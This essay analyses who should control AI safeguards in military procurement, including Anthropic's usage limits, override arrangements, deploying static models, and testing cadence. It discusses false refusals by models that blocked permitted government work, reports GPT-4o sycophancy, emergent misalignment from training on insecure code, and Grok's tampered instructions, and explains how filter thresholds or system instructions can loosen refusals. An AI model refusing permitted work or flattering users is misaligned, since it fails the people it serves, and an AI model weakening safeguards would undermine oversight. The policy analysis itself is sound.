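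The argument for letting the supplier set the safeguard is that it knows its product's limits better than the buyer does. An aircraft manufacturer can tell the Air Force how much weight a wing can bear without being accused of vetoing its decisions. Anthropic presented its limit on autonomous weapons in much the same way, saying that Claude could not yet do the job reliably.

The nuclear programme gave even more authority to people who built the weapons. Peurifoy, who refused to release new bombs without modern safety devices, worked at Sandia when a subsidiary of AT&T ran it for the government. A contractor's employee could therefore keep a weapon out of the stockpile because he thought it unsafe. But he had no authority over a weapon after delivery, including when the services might use it.

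Anthropic's restrictions only partly fit this model. A pilot in an emergency can exceed the manufacturer's limit and accept the risk, but Anthropic wanted its limit to bind the commander. Anthropic knows how Claude tends to fail, but it can't see how the department uses Claude, so it knows less about what a particular mission requires. Its reasons also went beyond reliability, since it said in its court filings that giving up the restrictions would erode its founding purpose. If reliability were the only concern, Anthropic could name a test and drop the restriction once a Claude model passed it.

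The limit on surveillance depends even less on knowledge of the product. Anthropic did warn about the model's behavior, saying that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but its larger objection was to gaps in existing law.

### Remedies for different objections

A statute is the best answer to the objection that a private company is making public policy. Congress could restrict AI surveillance of Americans, and the limit would apply whichever supplier's model the department used. In its defence authorization act for 2025, Congress took a similar step for nuclear weapons, making it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's decision to use them. But a statute is a poor way to deal with reliability, because a limit based on this year's models could be out of date before Congress votes on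 it again.

For reliability, Peurifoy's position suggests a better arrangement. Before delivery, the supplier would state which tasks its model can't do safely and provide the test results. The department would run its own tests, and a named official would have to sign any decision to go ahead against the supplier's advice. The official would then have the supplier's findings, but the supplier would not control the operation. The department could still ignore the warning, but the signature would record that it had received one.

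A government-held override deals with the objection that permission might come too late. It is easy to arrange when the limit is a contract term, because the parties can specify who may suspend it. It is harder when the limit comes from a model's training, unless the supplier delivers a less restrictive version in advance or puts the restriction in a separate filter that the department can switch off. OpenAI's classifiers could work this way if the department controlled them, but OpenAI could then no longer use them to enforce its limits independently. As with refusals, somebody independent needs to review how officials use the override.

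The department can buy from another supplier, as Lin's ruling allows, so forces are not stuck with terms they reject. But switching comes too late when an AI refuses in the middle of an attack, unless the department has already installed a second model. Switching also does nothing to preserve a worthwhile limit, because the department can choose a company that doesn't ask for one.

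## Whether safeguards can be corrected after deployment

Changing suppliers is drastic, so a military with a bad safeguard would usually rather correct it. That ought to be much easier with software than with a bomb. To make a warhead safer, engineers had to design a new part, build thousands of copies and open up weapons to install them. The first bomb with the modern electrical safety system entered service nine years after the 1968 standards. A software company can update its product for every customer overnight. If military AI can be updated the same way, a force can field an imperfect safeguard early and improve it as complaints come in.

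That fairly describes some AI safeguards, such as a rule about who approves a strike, but it poorly describes a refusal that comes from a model's training, the kind the Department of War fears most. Quick changes can also remove a good safeguard as easily as they fix a bad one.

### Four things that can change

When someone types a request into a military AI system, ordinary software first checks who the user is and what that user may do. The software then adds system instructions, which are text describing the model's job and how it should behave. The model writes a reply based on the instructions and the request. A separate filter may examine the request or the reply and block it.

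Training sets the numbers that make up the model, and answering questions doesn't alter them. Everything around the model can change while those numbers stay the same. An administrator can edit a list of permissions to let a second officer approve targets. Many filters give each request a risk score and block anything above a threshold, so raising the threshold lets more requests through. System instructions can change the model's behaviour because it reads them again with every request. If they describe the users as analysts who handle reports of violence, the model may write a summary it would otherwise have refused.

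A refusal that comes from training is harder to remove because no single number controls it. The developer has to make a new model by training the existing one on new examples, which changes many numbers at once and may affect replies on unrelated subjects.

| What changes | Example | Who can usually change it | What needs testing again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access and approval rules | Let a second officer approve targets | The military's administrators | Whether only the right people gained the permission |
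| External filter | Raise the score at which it blocks a request | Whoever runs the filter | What the filter now blocks and lets through |
| System instructions | Explain that users handle violent reports | Whoever runs the system | Replies on many subjects, because the model reads the text every time |
| Trained model | Train it to stop refusing such reports | The supplier | Everything |

OpenAI used two of these remedies in April 2025, after an update made its GPT-4o model flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it finished releasing the update on a Friday, saw the problem by Sunday, and changed the system instructions that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

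OpenAI could move that fast because it ran the service itself and already had an older model to go back to. The company's tests before release had missed the fault, although some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

### The static models on the department's systems

Anthropic could not have made the same repair on the Department of War's systems. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that models deployed there are static. They cannot "degrade or change on [their] own", and Anthropic cannot access them to alter or shut them down. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one, unlike companies updating conventional software, and the replacement has to pass the department's tests again.

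These facts came from declarations by two Anthropic executives. The government offered no contrary evidence, which is good reason to accept these facts, although no independent engineer had confirmed them for the court.

The arrangement protects the department from sabotage during an operation, but it also prevents the supplier from making quick repairs. If Anthropic learned that Claude was refusing a common request, it could not correct the deployed model the next day. OpenAI could respond sooner by updating its filters, but only because it keeps access that Anthropic lacks. A supplier with that access could also send changes the customer doesn't want.

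National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* warns that, under the D.C. Circuit's reading of the law, the government could label any developer who can push software updates a supply chain risk. To avoid that label, companies might give up the ability to correct their products remotely. A better arrangement would let suppliers send corrections to a holding area, and the department would install them after its own checks.

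### Drift, and the model three months away

In his risk assessment, Michael warned of "drift", in which Claude could "degrade as new data is introduced" by Anthropic. A static model can't drift in that way, because Anthropic would have to train a new model on the data and the department would have to install it. Lin noted that the government never explained why its own tests would miss such a change.

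Engineers more often use "drift" to mean that a static model gradually becomes less suited to its work as the world changes. If an enemy starts using a new nickname for its drones, a model trained earlier may miss every message that uses that name. Changes to the rest of the system can also matter. If administrators connect the model to a new collection of documents, its answers may change even though the model itself has not. The department therefore has reason to keep testing a model after approving it, whoever supplied it.

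The government had a better argument about future models. At the appeals hearing in May, its lawyer Sharon Swingle said there could be "red line" restrictions in the software "that the government isn't aware of", Bloomberg Government reported. Anthropic's lawyer replied that the company could not alter its tools without the military's permission. Both can be right, because Anthropic can add a new restriction only in a model that the department agrees to install, but the department might install it without noticing the restriction.

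Judge Gregory Katsas thought it hardly mattered whether the court considered the current model or the next one. He said "AI three months from now will be totally different from the AI of today", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*. He assumed the department would need the newer model by then, and it might. But Lin found that the department does not dispute that it controls when a new model goes into service. If it distrusts the next model, it can keep using the one it has tested, though it would then fall behind.

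His remark also weakens the case against Anthropic in one respect. As Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out, the majority opinion he later wrote cited Claude's refusals of government requests even though Anthropic had since resolved them. If AI changes completely in three months, last year's refusals are poor evidence about next year's model, and so are last year's successful tests, whichever company made the model.

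### How far behaviour shifts between versions

A model's willingness to answer sensitive questions can change a lot in three months. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models. One test used 100 sensitive questions that a model arguably should not answer directly. The two models changed in opposite directions: GPT-4 answered 21% of the questions in March and 5% in June, while GPT-3.5 went from 2% to 8%. These models are long out of date, and the study doesn't show how much military models change, but it shows why a buyer can't assume that a new version will refuse the same things as the last.

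Even a narrow change in training can have wide effects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with undisclosed security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the retrained model gave disturbing answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none.

Training a model to summarize violent intercepts is very different from training it to write bad code, and it probably has milder side effects. EdgeRunner AI altered its own military model in a way that is closer to what the department would want, and the model's average performance fell only slightly. But a small average loss could include a large loss on a particular task, so evaluators need to test more than the refusals they meant to fix.

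A comparison of overall refusal rates can hide new wrongful refusals. Suppose the old model wrongly refuses 60 of 3,000 test requests and the new one wrongly refuses 35. The new model may have fixed 40 old refusals and introduced 15 new ones, and a unit whose daily work includes those 15 requests would be worse off. Evaluators should run the same requests through both models and examine every request on which they differ.

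### Testing on a 30-day schedule

In the Department of War's January strategy, Hegseth wrote that the department cannot work with models that are "months or years old". His 30-day deadline for new models will be a "primary procurement criterion". He wants feedback from operators "within days not years" and updates that arrive "faster than the enemy can adapt".

This would help soldiers facing a false refusal, since they might get a better model within weeks. But the metrics Hegseth orders concern how fast the department deploys AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions. None of them directly counts errors or false refusals. Usage figures might reveal frequent refusals, since a tool that often refuses would probably lose users, but they would not show that a popular tool had started to make more mistakes.

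Past experience suggests that 30 days is ambitious. Microsoft took 18 months to make GPT-4 available in its top secret government cloud, which has no connection to the internet, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). Much of that time probably went into building the first system of its kind, and later models should take less. The department gave military organizations 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, six times as long as Hegseth allows for bringing in a new model. Changing suppliers is harder than installing the same supplier's next model, but the 180-day deadline suggests that the department did not expect to replace a model everywhere in a month.

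Replacing models frequently also limits what a force can learn from experience. Suppose staff check 200 real requests a day and a new model arrives every 30 days. To show with 95% confidence that the serious error rate is below one in 1,000, staff would need to check about 3,000 requests without finding a serious error. That would take 15 days, half of the model's time in service. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 such requests, or more than four years, and the force would go through about 50 models in that time.

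Evaluators can run hundreds of thousands of artificial requests in much less time, but models often answer artificial requests more readily than real ones, as the rewritten questions in the military refusal study showed. Earlier results still have some value if the new model resembles the old one, but the force can't add up the failure-free months of 50 different models as if they all came from one model. Stronglinks in nuclear weapons, by contrast, kept the same design for years, so tests of one copy remained good evidence about the others.

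The force could update AI more slowly for the most dangerous jobs. An office that drafts supply reports could adopt every new model within a month, while software that recommends targets might change once a year unless testers found a serious fault. The targeting software would use older AI, but testers would have much better evidence about how it fails.

### A false refusal on a disconnected network

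Suppose intelligence analysts on a classified network with no outside connection find that their model won't summarize intercepted messages describing violence. The table shows how long a fix might take. All the durations are assumptions, chosen to show which steps take time.

| Step, in days | Access rules | Filter | Instructions | New model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report the refusal and reproduce it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
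| Write an unclassified example for the supplier | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Make the change | 1 | 1 | 1 | 30 |
| Carry the new model onto the network | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Test it | 1 | 3 | 5 | 21 |
| Approve and install it | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 4 | 7 | 9 | 67 |

The access change would send these analysts' requests to a second model that refuses less. It takes four days only if that model is already on the network and approved for the work. Otherwise, the model has to go through most of the steps in the last column, except the training.

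Adjusting the filter helps only if the filter caused the refusal. Claude Gov has no filter that can block a request, so the analysts' only quick remedy would be to change the model's instructions. Instructions don't always overcome training, and the testers might find after a week that the model still refuses.

If the department waited for that result before contacting the supplier, the repair would take 73 days. If it asked for a new model at the start and tried new instructions in the meantime, the repair would take at most 67 days. The supplier can't see the department's prompts, so someone would have to write an example that reproduces the fault without revealing secrets. Writing one could take much longer than five days if the refusal depends on the wording of a classified message.

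The CDC's refusals may have been easier to fix. The court describes the remedy as work to "enable use of the model", which suggests Anthropic and its partners changed the agency's access or the filters rather than training a new model. Anthropic presumably also had access to the commercial version the agency was using.

Sixty-seven days is still fast by nuclear standards, but it doesn't fit Hegseth's schedule well. Two newer models might come out while the supplier was preparing the fix. The department would then probably get the fix in a later release, along with many changes it hadn't asked for. Under these assumptions, carrying a model onto the network, testing it and approving it would also take 31 days, one more than Hegseth allows. Testing takes up most of that time, so it is the obvious step to cut. A supplier could make the deadline easier to meet by handing over the model before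 its public release.

Correcting some AI safeguards takes physical work. If 5,000 drones sit in storage without a network connection, someone has to plug in each one to change the area in which it may attack. At 15 minutes per drone, ten technicians would need about 16 working days. A force could do that before a planned campaign but not during a surprise attack. Until the work was finished, some drones would follow the old limit and some the new.

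### Removing a safeguard as quickly as adding one

Nuclear safeguards were slow to adopt and slow to remove because they were hardware. A commander who disliked a weapon's stronglink would have needed engineers, money and time to remove it, and other officials would have had many chances to object. In contrast, an administrator could remove an approval step from an AI system by clearing a checkbox. If no statute requires that step, Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board, which is supposed to meet monthly, could waive it without a hearing in Congress.

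Some nuclear safeguards were less durable. If Blair was right that the Strategic Air Command set the Minuteman codes to zeros, it defeated those locks without removing any hardware. Even with hardware locks, somebody outside the unit had to check the settings, and AI systems have many more settings to check.

In May 2025, someone at the AI company xAI changed the system instructions for its chatbot Grok on the social network X. Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said the change was unauthorized and had bypassed its review process, and promised stricter reviews and round-the-clock monitoring. Two months later, another change outside the underlying model led Grok to post antisemitic remarks. xAI said the faulty code was in use for 16 hours. Neither change required training a new model, and the first apparently required only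 one person with access to the instructions.

A military could reduce this risk by requiring an independent second person to agree before anyone loosens a safeguard, as with overriding a refusal. A change that tightens a safeguard could take effect at once, unless it cut off something troops needed in a fight. In an emergency, a commander could loosen a safeguard alone, but the old setting would return after, say, 72 hours unless the second person agreed to extend the change. The system should also keep a record that the people making the changes can't edit.

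These rules would not protect a safeguard that comes from training. A new model may lack a refusal that the old one had, even if nobody decided to remove it. To catch this, the department would have to test each new model with the same unlawful requests it gave the old one and compare the refusals. The department could also keep the old model installed so it could switch back within hours if the new one was worse.

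Going back to the old model can't undo what the new one did while it was in use. If a faulty model produces a bad supply forecast, the force can correct the forecast and lose little. If it contributes to a missile strike on the wrong house, fixing the model the next day doesn't help the people who were inside. Fielding a safeguard early and improving it later therefore makes sense for the supply office, where mistakes do little harm and somebody will soon notice them. For weapons, the force needs to find the serious faults before it uses the system.
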